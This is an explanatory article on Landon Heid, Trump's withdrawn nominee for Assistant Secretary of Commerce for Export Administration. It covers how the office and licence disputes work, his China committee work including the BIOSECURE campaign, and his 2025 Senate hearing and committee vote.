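# Landon Heid: career and the withdrawn nomination as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration

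## What does the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration do?

The Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration is in charge of writing US export controls, including those on AI chips, and licensing exports under them. President Donald Trump nominated Landon Heid, a former US diplomat and congressional aide, for the post in February 2025. The full Senate did not confirm Heid, and Trump withdrew the nomination in September 2025. When Trump chose Heid, Karen Freifeld of Reuters called Heid a "China hawk" and pointed to Heid's work on technology policy for the House Select Committee on China.

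The last person the Senate had confirmed to the job was Thea Rozman Kendler, a lawyer who spent ten years in the counsel's office of the Bureau of Industry and Security and then prosecuted export-control cases at the Justice Department. According to her official bureau biography, *Thea Kendler*, the Senate confirmed her unanimously. Congress.wiki's *PN25-17*, a copy of the nomination record, lists Heid as the replacement for Kendler, who had resigned.

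### Where the office sits

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces US export controls on items with both civilian and military uses, and licenses their export. The same advanced chip, for example, can train a customer-service chatbot or run simulations for a weapons laboratory.

The Secretary of Commerce holds most of the legal power over these exports. The Secretary delegates that power to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS and may delegate it again, on conditions, under the U.S. Department of Commerce's standing order *Under Secretary for Industry and Security* (2022). Two assistant secretaries serve below the under secretary, one for Export Administration and one for Export Enforcement. The president appoints both with the Senate's consent. The U.S. Code's *Assistant Secretaries of Commerce* gives them only the duty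 of assisting the under secretary, so the assistant secretary for Export Administration relies on delegated authority.

Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Bureau of Industry and Security* (2017), the order on the bureau's structure, the assistant secretary advises the under secretary on policy, directs the offices that issue regulations and decide licence applications, and chairs the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where departments settle disputes over individual licences. The under secretary "determines the policy". Until 2017, the assistant secretary also ran the whole bureau whenever the under secretary's post was vacant, under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Under Secretary for Industry and Security*, the 2012 version of the delegation order. A deputy under secretary now has that role.

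Kendler reorganised the offices in 2024. In a speech printed by the trade newsletter WTTL, she described two branches, each under a deputy assistant secretary. Strategic Trade handles licensing, outreach and training. Technology Security does analysis, looks after the defence industrial base and runs "Section 232" investigations, the national-security inquiries into imports that presidents use to justify tariffs.

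Export Enforcement's special agents handle chip smuggling cases, and can make arrests, execute search warrants and seize goods on their way out of the country. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, that the agents had helped obtain an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. The unit had 299 positions, and Kessler wanted 669. Its agents answer to the other assistant secretary. Export Administration writes the rules that smugglers evade, which specify which chips need a licence and for which destinations.

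*Opening Remarks by Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration Thea Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) describes a case from her time as a prosecutor that shows the same division of work. A Russian buyer wanted radiation-hardened chips from an American manufacturer but learned that export controls barred the shipment. According to the indictment, the buyer then set up a company in Bulgaria, a NATO member that gets easier treatment under US rules, and had the chips forwarded from there to Russia. The manufacturer knew of the plan and agreed to pay just under $500,000. Officials doing the kind of work Export Administration does had set different rules for Russia and Bulgaria, and investigators and prosecutors had to deal with the people who exploited the difference.

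The two arms depend on each other. Enforcement analysts check the foreign buyers in licence applications and send their recommendations to the licensing officers. Export Administration's engineers make the technical assessments and licensing determinations needed for enforcement cases, and Kessler asked Congress for 38 more positions for that work.

### The law and the tools

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For years before it, presidents had used emergency powers to keep the system created by an expired 1979 statute running. One motive for the new Act was to create permanent statutory authority, according to *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, by the law firm Akin Gump. In the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), Congress instructs the government to use export controls to preserve US military superiority, but "only after full consideration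 of the impact on the economy". Much of the argument over AI chips is about how to weigh military superiority against economic impact.

The basic tool is the Commerce Control List, which catalogues items by technical description. An exporter finds the entry that fits the product. That entry, the destination, the buyer and the intended use together determine whether the sale needs an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country. The licence covers only the parties and the use described in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice.

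The Entity List restricts exports according to the buyer rather than the product. It is the BIS list of foreign companies and other bodies to which exporters may not send controlled US items without a licence, so a part that one firm can buy freely may need a licence when sold to a listed firm. Kendler told exporters in 2022 that BIS was increasingly using the list to show them "which specific transactions need extra scrutiny". The interagency End-User Review Committee picks the names, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS leadership and offices*. BIS added 466 names in 2023.

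Factories in Asia make most advanced chips, so neither list would be much use for controlling them if US law covered only goods made in America. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. A processor made in Taiwan can need a US licence, even if it never enters the United States, because the factory used American software and machines to make it.

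In January 2025 the Biden administration combined several of these tools in the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. The rule largely exempted close allies, capped sales to most other countries and continued to shut out China. The Trump administration never enforced it and set out to revoke and replace it. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* that Commerce had withdrawn its draft of a new rule in March 2026.

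In the 2024 speech, Kendler described how licensing officers, many of them engineers, worked with the intelligence agencies to understand the threat from China's access to advanced chips. They then mapped the key technologies that China could get only from the United States and its allies, and that map became the basis of the rule restricting China's purchases of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The drafters of such rules have unusual freedom because Congress exempted most work under the 2018 Act from the ordinary federal requirements on public comment and court review of regulations. However, the administration must give the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee advance notice of proposed amendments. The Senate Banking Committee also examines nominees for the post.

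### A disputed chip licence, step by step

Suppose an American company wants to ship servers containing advanced AI chips to a data centre in a country where the sale needs a licence. The example has to be invented because the 2018 Act generally keeps licence applications secret. President Clinton (1995) set the licensing procedure by executive order in *Administration of Export Controls*, and the current version is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*. All time periods in the procedure are in calendar days.

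Deadlines are counted from the day BIS registers the application. By day 9, BIS must ask for missing information, return the application because the sale needs no licence, approve it, announce an intention to deny it, or refer it to other departments. This application goes to Defense, State and Energy at the same time. Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear risks, and State at a wider range of issues, including terrorism, crime control and sanctions.

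The departments have 30 days, until day 39 of the case, to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must explain why and cite both the statute and the regulation that support its reasons. A department that misses the deadline is legally considered to have no objection. For example, Defense might recommend denial because it distrusts the data centre's owners, while State would approve if the buyer reports who uses the servers, and Energy and Commerce would approve without conditions.

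Because the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, a working-level body within Export Administration's part of BIS. The company can appear in person. The departments argue their positions, but the committee's chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, decides alone and must announce the decision by day 53. BIS's own description of the committee, *Operating Committee (OC)*, is less strict about this deadline and gives 14 days as an average rather than a limit. In 2018 Congress made an exception for jet-engine hot sections, commercial communications satellites and "emerging or foundational technology", on which the committee may decide by majority. AI chips could fall into the last category if the government chose to treat them that way.

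If the chair approves the sale with State's condition, Defense has five days, until day 58, to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone properly acting as one, must make the appeal in writing. The appeal is the first step that involves the assistant secretary for Export Administration, who chairs that committee.

The committee decides by majority vote within 11 days, by day 69. Clinton's order gave seats to Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. That agency has since become part of the State Department, so four votes remain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA attend without voting. In this example, Defense loses three to one. If State had changed its mind, the vote would have been tied two to two, and neither the order nor the regulation provides a way to break a tie, such as a casting vote for the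 chair.

Defense can appeal further, but only the Secretary of Defense can now sign the appeal. It must go to the Export Administration Review Board by day 74. The Secretary of Commerce chairs the Board, and the other members are the heads of the same departments. The Board also decides by majority vote and must do so by day 85. A department head who loses there has five more days to appeal to the president.

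The government must settle every application or refer it to the president within 90 days of registration. Cases can last longer because the clock stops while the company answers questions, officials check the buyer abroad, or the State Department seeks assurances from a foreign government.

Export Administration processed nearly 40,000 applications in 2023, according to Kendler. The Operating Committee heard 614 of them, about 1.5 percent, the Advisory Committee reviewed 45, and none reached the Board. The average application took 32 days, but that figure excludes applications for China, which matter most in the dispute over chips. The small number of escalated cases doesn't prove that the departments mostly agree, because a department that expects to be outvoted may settle for conditions early, and these figures would not include that disagreement.

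### What the assistant secretary can decide alone

The assistant secretary has the most influence over applications that no other department disputes. BIS is supposed to decide as many applications as it can without referring them to other departments, which may also waive their right to review whole categories. Officers under the assistant secretary's direction make those decisions and set Commerce's position on the applications that other departments do review. Across tens of thousands of applications a year, instructions to these officers about which buyers to suspect or what conditions to attach can matter more than any committee vote.

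When another department objects to a licensing decision, the assistant secretary has only one of four votes, although the chair of the Operating Committee, a subordinate, can decide a disputed licence alone. A company has 20 days to respond to a notice that BIS intends to deny its application. If the denial becomes final, the company has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary, who ranks above the assistant secretary, or to an official the under secretary designates.

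Rulemaking involves still more officials. The assistant secretary directs the drafting, but the under secretary sets the policy, and the 2018 Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult State, Defense and Energy, as appropriate, on what goes on the lists. The president, in whose name the system operates, can change its direction at any time. An assistant secretary who wanted tighter controls on AI chips could have a rule drafted and argue for it, but could not put it into force over the under secretary's objection.

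## What did Heid do before the nomination?

Landon Heid spent about five years as a diplomat and then worked for the House Select Committee on China. A one-paragraph biography from PLI, which runs training courses for lawyers, lists his degrees and postings but doesn't date them. He has a bachelor's degree in finance from the University of Missouri and a master's in international affairs from George Washington University.

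### The State Department

Heid was a Foreign Service Officer, a career diplomat. He told senators in *Prepared Statement of Landon J. Heid* (2025) that he was at the US Embassy in Beijing during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Neither Heid nor PLI says what his job there was.

Heid also worked in the Bureau of Intelligence and Research, the State Department's intelligence office. Its analysts assess information collected by embassies and other agencies, and write for diplomats.

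His last posting was in the State Department's Office of China Coordination, often called China House, whose job was to keep China policy consistent across the department. According to PLI, he covered export controls and US-China technology competition there. This was the part of his diplomatic career most relevant to the later nomination, because the State Department is one of the departments that review export licence applications. PLI's biography does not show whether Heid handled individual applications or worked only on broader policy.

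### The House Select Committee on China

Heid then became a professional staff member on the committee, covering technology. He was there for at least part of 2024 and stayed until Trump picked him, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Suggests 50% Rule for Entity List*.

The committee investigates and makes recommendations but cannot take up bills, so much of its work consists of hearings, reports and letters to government departments. Staff usually draft such letters and members sign them, so Heid's name would not appear on the letters described below even if he had drafted them. The main evidence for his part in them is a February 2025 Reuters report in which Freifeld wrote that Heid "was behind a drumbeat of actions by the committee". She did not explain how she knew this, and neither Heid nor the White House immediately responded to her request for comment.

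### The campaign against Chinese biotech companies

Freifeld links Heid to a 2024 push to restrict business with BGI, WuXi AppTec, WuXi Biologics and other Chinese biotech firms. BGI is known for genetic sequencing. The two WuXi companies develop and manufacture drugs for other companies, including American ones.

On 25 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the committee's Republican chairman, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, introduced the BIOSECURE Act. According to Mayer Brown's *House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Introduces the BIOSECURE Act* (2024), the bill was meant to keep US taxpayers' money away from foreign biotech companies that posed a security concern. Under the bill, federal agencies could not buy from those companies or contract with firms that used their equipment or services.

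Less than three weeks later, Gallagher led a bipartisan group of lawmakers who asked three departments to investigate WuXi AppTec and consider restricting it. They wanted the company and WuXi Biologics added to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the "1260H list"), a Treasury list that limits investment, and the BIS Entity List. In their letter (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2024), the lawmakers wrote that officials from two military medical universities sat on a WuXi AppTec committee for spotting promising researchers, and that military-linked funds had invested in the company. They also alleged that WuXi AppTec had a likely role in enabling genocide in Xinjiang. Their evidence for that charge was indirect. WuXi AppTec and a sanctioned Xinjiang organisation each ran a genetic testing centre under the same national programme.

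In March, Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi asked the Pentagon to list seven more firms. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that four of them were BGI subsidiaries. BGI itself was already on the list.

Executives at American biotech companies objected early, contacting members of Congress because they feared losing access to the WuXi companies' services, according to BioCentury's *Anti-China biotech bills raise alarms at U.S. biotechs* (2024). Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update* estimates that moving production of a biological drug to another manufacturer takes 12 to 24 months. In May 2024, WuXi AppTec sent the Pentagon a rebuttal that denied it was a security threat and argued that its investments in American factories and laboratories could make supply chains less vulnerable, according to BioCentury's *How WuXi AppTec is battling the Biosecure Act*.

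When the biotech trade association BIO criticised the bill, committee chairman Gallagher wrote to the attorney general that BIO might be acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to BioCentury's *House committee heats up attack on WuXi AppTec* (2024). The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party announced that he had requested a briefing on whether the foreign-agent law covered BIO's lobbying, and suggestions for changing the law so that trade associations in BIO's position would have to register. No source connects Heid with the letter.

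Congress was far more receptive than the industry. The Wire China reported that US intelligence officials told senators in a confidential briefing that WuXi had passed American intellectual property to Beijing without consent, an allegation that outsiders could not check. It also reported that the Senate Homeland Security Committee later approved its version of the bill 11 to 1. In May the House Oversight Committee approved the House version 40 to 1, according to BioWorld. By then the sponsors had softened it. Axios (2024) reported that the new draft let existing arrangements run until 2032, which gave drug companies time to find other suppliers, and added a fifth company to its list of restricted companies.

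The House passed the bill in 2024, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, and Representative Jim McGovern, a Democrat, were among those who opposed naming companies in the text, and thought the bill gave those companies too little due process. Arnold & Porter's *Congress Revisits the BIOSECURE Act* (2025) describes how the Senate sponsors revised the bill in July 2025 to meet such concerns. The due process objection was different from the industry's, because a member could believe every allegation about WuXi AppTec and still think that Congress should not punish a company by name without giving it a chance to answer.

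Trump signed a revised BIOSECURE Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The act names no companies, according to Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law Limiting Grants With Biotechnology Companies of Concern*. The White House budget office must compile the first list by 18 December 2026. The office can include biotech companies that are on the Pentagon's list, or others that it finds are controlled by a foreign adversary and pose a security risk. The restrictions cover only federally funded work, so a drug company can still hire a listed firm for a project that involves no federal contract, grant or loan. Greenberg Traurig expects the prohibitions to begin around late summer 2028 if agencies use all the time the law allows.

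In June 2026, more than two years after the lawmakers' letter, the Pentagon put WuXi AppTec on its list as they had asked, but left out WuXi Biologics. WuXi AppTec sued, and on 7 August a federal judge blocked the designation because the Pentagon had misread its own evidence. Officials had cited a "5.32% stake" in WuXi AppTec held by a fund of the state aerospace company AVIC. According to Greenberg Traurig, the fund had actually invested 5.32% of its money in WuXi AppTec and owned about 0.001% of the company.

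The ruling is relevant to the 2024 campaign because the lawmakers' letter had also listed an AVIC fund's investment among WuXi AppTec's military ties, without giving its size. But the judge was reviewing the Pentagon's reasoning and did not decide whether the lawmakers' other allegations were true. The Pentagon removed the company from its list in November "without prejudice to relisting", according to the official notice quoted in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The budget office could still put WuXi AppTec on its own list.

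The campaign affected business long before any ban took effect. BioWorld reported in July 2024 that US life sciences companies' confidence in Chinese partners had fallen by 30 to 50 percent in a survey by the consultancy LEK. The judge in the WuXi AppTec case found that customers had cancelled contracts within weeks of the Pentagon's listing.

BGI has fared worse than WuXi AppTec. It remains on the Pentagon's list, and because it was already listed when Trump signed the Act, its existing contracts would not get the five-year grace period that the law gives companies listed later. In October 2026 the Trump administration also banned imports from BGI and two affiliates over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, which BGI denies (Tang, 2026, *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*).

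### The warning about Hong Kong

On 25 November 2024, Krishnamoorthi and John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher as chairman, wrote to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen about Hong Kong. They called the city a "global leader" in re-exporting banned Western technology to Russia, setting up front companies to buy Iranian oil, and running "ghost ships" that trade illegally with North Korea. Their letter, posted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, mainly concerns banks, but the re-exports to Russia are an export-control problem because a chip that leaves the United States legally for Hong Kong can continue to a Russian weapons factory.

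The letter's best evidence concerns that trade. The lawmakers cited research showing that nearly 40 percent of the goods shipped from Hong Kong to Russia in 2023 were on a list of items, such as semiconductors, that Russia most needs for its war in Ukraine. CNN (2024) gives the period as August to December 2023, so the figure may not hold for the whole year. The lawmakers cited Treasury announcements for their claims about Iran and North Korea but gave no comparable numbers.

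Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked for a briefing on American banks' ties with Hong Kong banks and on what the Treasury planned to do, but did not ask for sanctions on any particular bank. Yellen had less than two months left in office, and Isaac Stone Fish, who runs the research firm Strategy Risks, told CNN that he expected her successor, Scott Bessent, to take a harder line on China even if Yellen did nothing.

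Hong Kong's officials dispute that they should enforce American restrictions, saying the city has no obligation to carry out sanctions that other countries impose on their own. The city's leader, John Lee, said in 2022 that his government would "laugh off" US sanctions. Li (2024) wrote in *China hawks stick beaks into HK's financial status*, published in the state newspaper China Daily, that the two lawmakers had offered no convincing evidence. That claim goes too far, given the trade figures, although the letter does not show that Hong Kong's banks knew what they were financing.

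Export Compliance Daily attributes the warning to the committee and mentions Heid only as the committee's technology aide at the time. The letter does not name him, and its focus on banking makes it harder to infer that he wrote it than if it had been about chips.

### Support for worldwide AI chip licensing

On 2 January 2025, when BIS was about to publish the AI Diffusion Rule, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and "strongly" encouraged her to go ahead. They argued that controls aimed only at shipments to China could not work, because China was getting around existing controls through foreign subsidiaries and by renting computing power from data centres abroad.

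In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), the lawmakers also asked for conditions on other countries' access. They wrote that no country with a Chinese military base should receive advanced chips. Countries that hosted cloud computing infrastructure from the Chinese technology company Huawei should face limits on access to the weights of closed American AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which its developer keeps private). The lawmakers also wanted BIS to update the rules more than once a year. They were less committed to the details of the draft, and allowed that "reasonable minds can differ" about its complexity.

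BIS published the rule later that month. The letter probably had little to do with that, since the draft was almost finished when the lawmakers wrote. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally did so in November 2026. The new regulation drops the worldwide system but addresses both loopholes in the letter. It restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries, and requires exporters to check whether their customers have Chinese owners. It also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies.

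Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, argued against the Biden rule at Heid's hearing in April 2025. He shared its aims but called it "misguided" and said it set arbitrary limits on chip purchases by about 150 countries, including allies such as Israel. He said buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to cheap Chinese ones or build their own AI industries outside US controls.

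Ricketts and the committee's leaders disagreed about how much leverage the United States had. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi believed that other countries wanted American AI badly enough to distance themselves from Beijing to get it. If Ricketts was right about the alternatives, tough conditions would drive some of those countries towards China. Who is right depends largely on how good Chinese chips are and how many China can export, and neither the letter nor Ricketts's remarks included figures on either.

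Freifeld mentioned the committee's support for licensing directly after her sentence about Heid's "drumbeat of actions". She clearly meant readers to connect the two, but she did not attribute the support for licensing to Heid individually, as she did with the biotech push.

### Why Reuters called Heid a "China hawk"

A China hawk favours confronting Beijing, for example through sanctions and trade restrictions, over accommodating it. Freifeld used the term for Heid in February and again in September 2025, when Trump withdrew the nomination. Her evidence in February was mainly the biotech campaign, rather than anything he had said or published. Heid's own account of his career supports the label, since he told senators that in every job he had focused on the threat from the Chinese Communist Party.

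That outlook was common where he worked. *Hong Kong Is Becoming Hub for Financial Crime, U.S. Lawmakers Say*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, described the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat as leading China hawks too. The term "China hawk" is too broad to show what Heid thought about a particular chip rule, since Ricketts wanted to keep advanced technology from China but opposed the licensing system that the committee had endorsed.

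## What did Heid tell the Senate, and how did the committee vote?

The Senate received Heid's nomination on 11 February 2025, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025). It was part of a batch of 56, as Congress.wiki shows, and went to the Senate Banking Committee. By the committee's hearing on 10 April, the Senate had confirmed Jeffrey Kessler as under secretary, the official to whom Heid would have reported.

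Heid shared the hearing with five other nominees, for jobs at the housing department, the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and Commerce. Trump's new tariffs had just shaken financial markets, and export controls got little attention in the opening remarks. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, talked mostly about the tariffs and the Federal Reserve nominee, Michelle Bowman. In her *Opening Statement*, Warren (2025) did not name Heid but said the three Treasury and Commerce nominees deserved their own hearing.

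### The prepared statement and the questions from Ricketts

Heid's prepared statement was almost entirely about China. He told senators that whichever country dominated technologies such as AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and advanced semiconductors would shape the world's economic order. He cited Xi Jinping's call for China to occupy the "commanding heights" of technological competition, and Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian technology to military use. He said that arguably no agency was more central to that competition than BIS.

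Heid presented export controls as bipartisan policy. Trump had imposed sweeping controls on Huawei in his first term, and the Biden administration had followed with controls on advanced chip technology. Trump called for closing loopholes in the system on the first day of his second term, and Heid promised to work with Congress to do that. He also said the United States needed its allies' help because it did not have all the most advanced technologies. The most advanced chipmaking machines, for example, come from the Netherlands. Heid did not mention Russia in his statement, though Warren later opposed him on that subject.

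Senator Pete Ricketts asked about Hong Kong's growing role in helping China and other adversaries get around US controls. Heid said he would "hit the ground running" on the problem, which the House Select Committee on China had raised while he worked there. Ricketts also wanted Heid's help in developing "alternatives" to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the senator called a "rushed midnight" rule. Export Compliance Daily did not report a reply from Heid to that request. The request was awkward because the select committee, which Heid had just left, had urged the Biden administration to issue the rule, and the Trump administration had not yet announced its plans for it.

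### A 50 percent rule for the Entity List

Heid made his most specific proposal in answer to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Banks was concerned that the Chinese company DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore and used them to develop its new AI model.

Heid replied that BIS should change how the Entity List works. BIS did not automatically restrict a listed company's subsidiaries, so the company could use them to buy what it could no longer buy itself. Heid said companies could tell the Commerce Department, "That's my Malaysian entity. You didn't put it on the Entity List."

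Heid wanted to copy a rule from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs US financial sanctions. Under that rule, sanctions also apply to any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties, even if the company itself isn't listed. Heid called the change "a simple fix you could do relatively quickly", and BIS issued a similar rule later in 2025.

Suppose BIS has listed a Chinese electronics company that owns 60 percent of a Malaysian distributor. Under the rules in force when Heid testified, the listing did not by itself restrict sales to the distributor. Under a 50 percent rule, an American exporter would need the same licences to supply the distributor as to supply the parent. The rule would not apply if the parent owned only 49 percent, even if it ran the distributor, because the test is ownership rather than control. A listed company could therefore avoid the rule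 by selling part of its stake to a friendly investor.

If two listed companies own 30 percent and 25 percent of the distributor, neither owns half, but together they own 55 percent. The Treasury adds up the stakes of all sanctioned owners, so a faithful copy of its rule would cover this distributor too. If BIS counted each owner separately, listed companies could avoid the rule by setting up joint ventures with one another. Heid's remarks, as Export Compliance Daily reported them, did not make clear which method he wanted.

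The rule appeals to BIS because it is fast. A company can register a new subsidiary much faster than officials can discover it, agree to list it and publish its name. Under a 50 percent rule, the restriction would apply from the day the subsidiary existed.

Exporters object that the rule would shift the work of tracing ownership to them. Besides checking a customer's name and address against a published list, they would have to find out who owns the customer, who owns those owners, and whether anything has changed since the last order. Indirect ownership counts under the Treasury's rule. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a distributor, the distributor is covered, although the listed company's effective share is only a quarter. Ownership records can be out of date or closed to foreigners, and an exporter that makes a mistake may face penalties.

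Large exporters already make such checks to comply with Treasury sanctions, so the objection is weaker for them. Smaller firms with many customers in China would have more new work. Heid's "simple fix" would mainly reduce the work for BIS, which would have to write one rule instead of identifying thousands of subsidiaries.

The proposal also addressed only part of what worried Banks. A 50 percent rule would not cover an independent reseller in Singapore that had no listed company among its owners but bought chips and passed them on to a Chinese customer. It also would not have restricted DeepSeek's subsidiaries, because BIS had not listed DeepSeek. Heid did not suggest that one rule would be enough, and told the committee that keeping restricted technology from China would be a "continuous battle every single day".

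### The written answers to Warren

Warren also sent Heid 24 written questions. The committee released his answers on 5 May, the day before it voted. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Questions for Mr. Landon Heid* (2025), Warren asked six times whether he would commit to something, and he said yes three times.

| What Warren asked Heid to commit to | Heid's answer |
|---|---|
| Give Congress timely and full answers to its requests for licensing information | Yes |
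| Review licence applications from states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates rigorously, weighing profits against risks to US leadership | Yes |
| Use the Defense Production Act to collect information on weak points in supply chains | Yes |
| Keep a requirement that US companies hold 50 percent of their computing infrastructure at home | No commitment: Trump wants "robust, domestic compute capacity" |
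| Update the controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing at least once a year | No commitment to a schedule: updates should be frequent |
| Take no pay from companies that BIS regulates for at least four years after leaving | No commitment beyond the existing ethics rules |

The promise on licensing information was the easiest to check. Licence applications are generally secret, but the 2018 Act lets the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committee ask for information about them, and Warren was entitled to do so. The promise of a rigorous review was much vaguer, since an official could approve or refuse every Gulf application and still claim to have kept it.

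On the purpose of export controls, Heid wrote that "BIS is a national security agency" and that he would consider competitiveness and jobs as long as this did not jeopardise security. When Warren asked him to identify a past failure, he did not name one, but said that any Chinese access to critical technology called for an analysis of whether to tighten controls.

Warren asked whether the United States should use export controls to restrict the spread of its most advanced AI chips. Heid answered that China's Communist Party was more determined than anyone else to get American AI, whether by smuggling or through "third-country carve outs", and that the rules had to address this. In effect, he supported restrictions on China, but he did not say whether buyers elsewhere should face caps, which was the main dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule.

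A Chinese company that cannot import a controlled product may still be able to use it by logging in to a computer in the United States. Warren asked whether export controls should prohibit this too, giving the example of software for designing advanced semiconductors. Heid promised to work to keep China from reaching controlled technology "either through direct imports or remotely", but he did not say whether export controls were the right way to do it.

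**Chipmaking equipment and CXMT.** Warren asked what steps Heid would take to strengthen the controls on chipmaking equipment, given that Huawei had produced 7-nanometre chips with the help of American technology. He said the country could not allow Huawei to make such gains, but named no steps. She then asked whether he would consider adding ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) to the Entity List and applying the foreign direct product rule to it. CXMT makes memory chips, which AI processors need in large quantities. Heid replied that any Chinese firm advancing in technology important for AI should face "intense scrutiny". An assistant secretary could not have promised to list the company, because a committee of several departments makes that decision, but Heid could have said he would consider it.

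Heid was more forthcoming about allies and tariffs. When the United States stops selling to a Chinese company, an ally's firms may take the business, a practice known as backfilling. Heid wrote that Washington should consider "the range of tools in our toolkit, to include tariffs", to discourage it. He also said he would talk to allies "directly, early, and often". He thought the United States should act alone when an export posed a serious or unique threat, and then press other countries to match its controls. His example of when not to act alone was a case where the foreign product was better than the American one and a control would bring negligible benefits, so he did not rule out controls on American products that had equally good foreign rivals.

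**Industry influence.** Warren pointed to reports of a "disturbing degree" of industry access to BIS and asked how Heid would deal with it. She also asked whether he would treat lobbyists who had given money to Trump's campaign the same as those who had not. Heid did not say that he would, and gave both questions the same word-for-word answer that national security came first and he would make sure that he and his staff acted accordingly.

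Six Democrats on the committee had written to the administration in March about a $20 million cut to BIS's funding (Export Compliance Daily, *More Senators Criticize Administration's BIS Funding Cut*, 2025). In a press release about the letter, they called the decision illegal (Senate Banking Committee, *Senate Banking Democrats Probe Trump Administration on National Security Impact*, 2025). Warren asked Heid whether BIS needed more money and technical experts, and whether possible staff cuts concerned him. He said BIS should have adequate resources and offered to work with Congress on them, but did not mention the cuts.

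Warren asked whether Heid would ever take a company off the Entity List, or relax controls on a technology such as semiconductors, "at the behest of President Xi Jinping". He answered only "No". She then asked when it would be appropriate to ease export controls on Russia, and whether he agreed that the United States should keep its arms embargo while Russia threatened Ukraine and its neighbours. Heid wrote that BIS should use its tools "consistent with the foreign policy set forth by the President".

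Heid's Russia answer describes the law accurately, because the president can redirect the whole system. But the president has the same power over controls on China, and Heid answered that question for himself. The wording of the questions explains part of the difference. Hardly any nominee would admit to being willing to take instructions from Xi, and Heid's "No" did not rule out easing controls because Trump wanted a trade deal. The administration later suspended some controls in trade talks with Beijing, and four Democratic senators protested in *Wyden, Schumer, Warren, and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*, published by Ron Wyden's office. On Russia, Warren was asking Heid to reject in advance something Trump might want to offer Moscow in negotiations over the war, though Heid could still have said he would advise against it.

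He was also vague about the smuggling of Western technology to Russia through countries such as China, Turkey, Kyrgyzstan and India. He said he intended to review licensing policies and "explore ways to address the problem".

### The committee vote

The committee approved Heid 13 to 11 on 6 May, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls*.

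The chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, briefly argued for Heid. In his *Opening Statement*, Scott (2025) said that Heid had the "background and expertise" to keep the United States technologically ahead of competitors like China. He had said nearly the same thing at the April hearing, but with "perspective" in place of "expertise", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Qualifications of Trump Administration, Financial Regulator Nominees* (2025). He did not mention any of Heid's jobs or the 50 percent rule either time. His main argument on 6 May, that the government needed qualified people quickly, applied to all six nominees.

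Warren criticised Heid for refusing to rule out lifting the export controls aimed at Russia's war effort. That week, on 5 May, she and Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, had led a letter urging the administration to put more sanctions on Moscow, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Democrats Push Trump Administration to Boost Russia Sanctions* (2025). Before the vote she also posted dozens of what she called "troubling responses" from several nominees, Banking Dive reported. Her reported objection to Heid was not about his hard line on China, since her questions had pressed him to go further on CXMT, chipmaking equipment and remote access.

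The party-line split may not reflect much about Heid in particular, since Bowman advanced by the same 13 to 11. But John Hurley, Trump's choice to run the Treasury's work on terrorism and financial crime, got 14 votes to 10, so at least one Democrat must have supported him. Warren had criticised Hurley over Russia too, because he refused to say that it started the war, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Treasury Undersecretary Nominee Advances, Plans Review of Sanctions Listings* (2025). A nominee could therefore face objections over Russia and still win Democratic support.

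Scott reported the nomination to the full Senate the same day, without a printed report explaining the committee's reasons. The *Executive Calendar* for 7 May listed Heid as number 116 among the nominations the Senate could take up (Creviston, 2025). More than fifty others had lower numbers, and some had been waiting since March. The Senate does not have to follow the numerical order, so the timing of a final vote depended largely on its Republican leaders.

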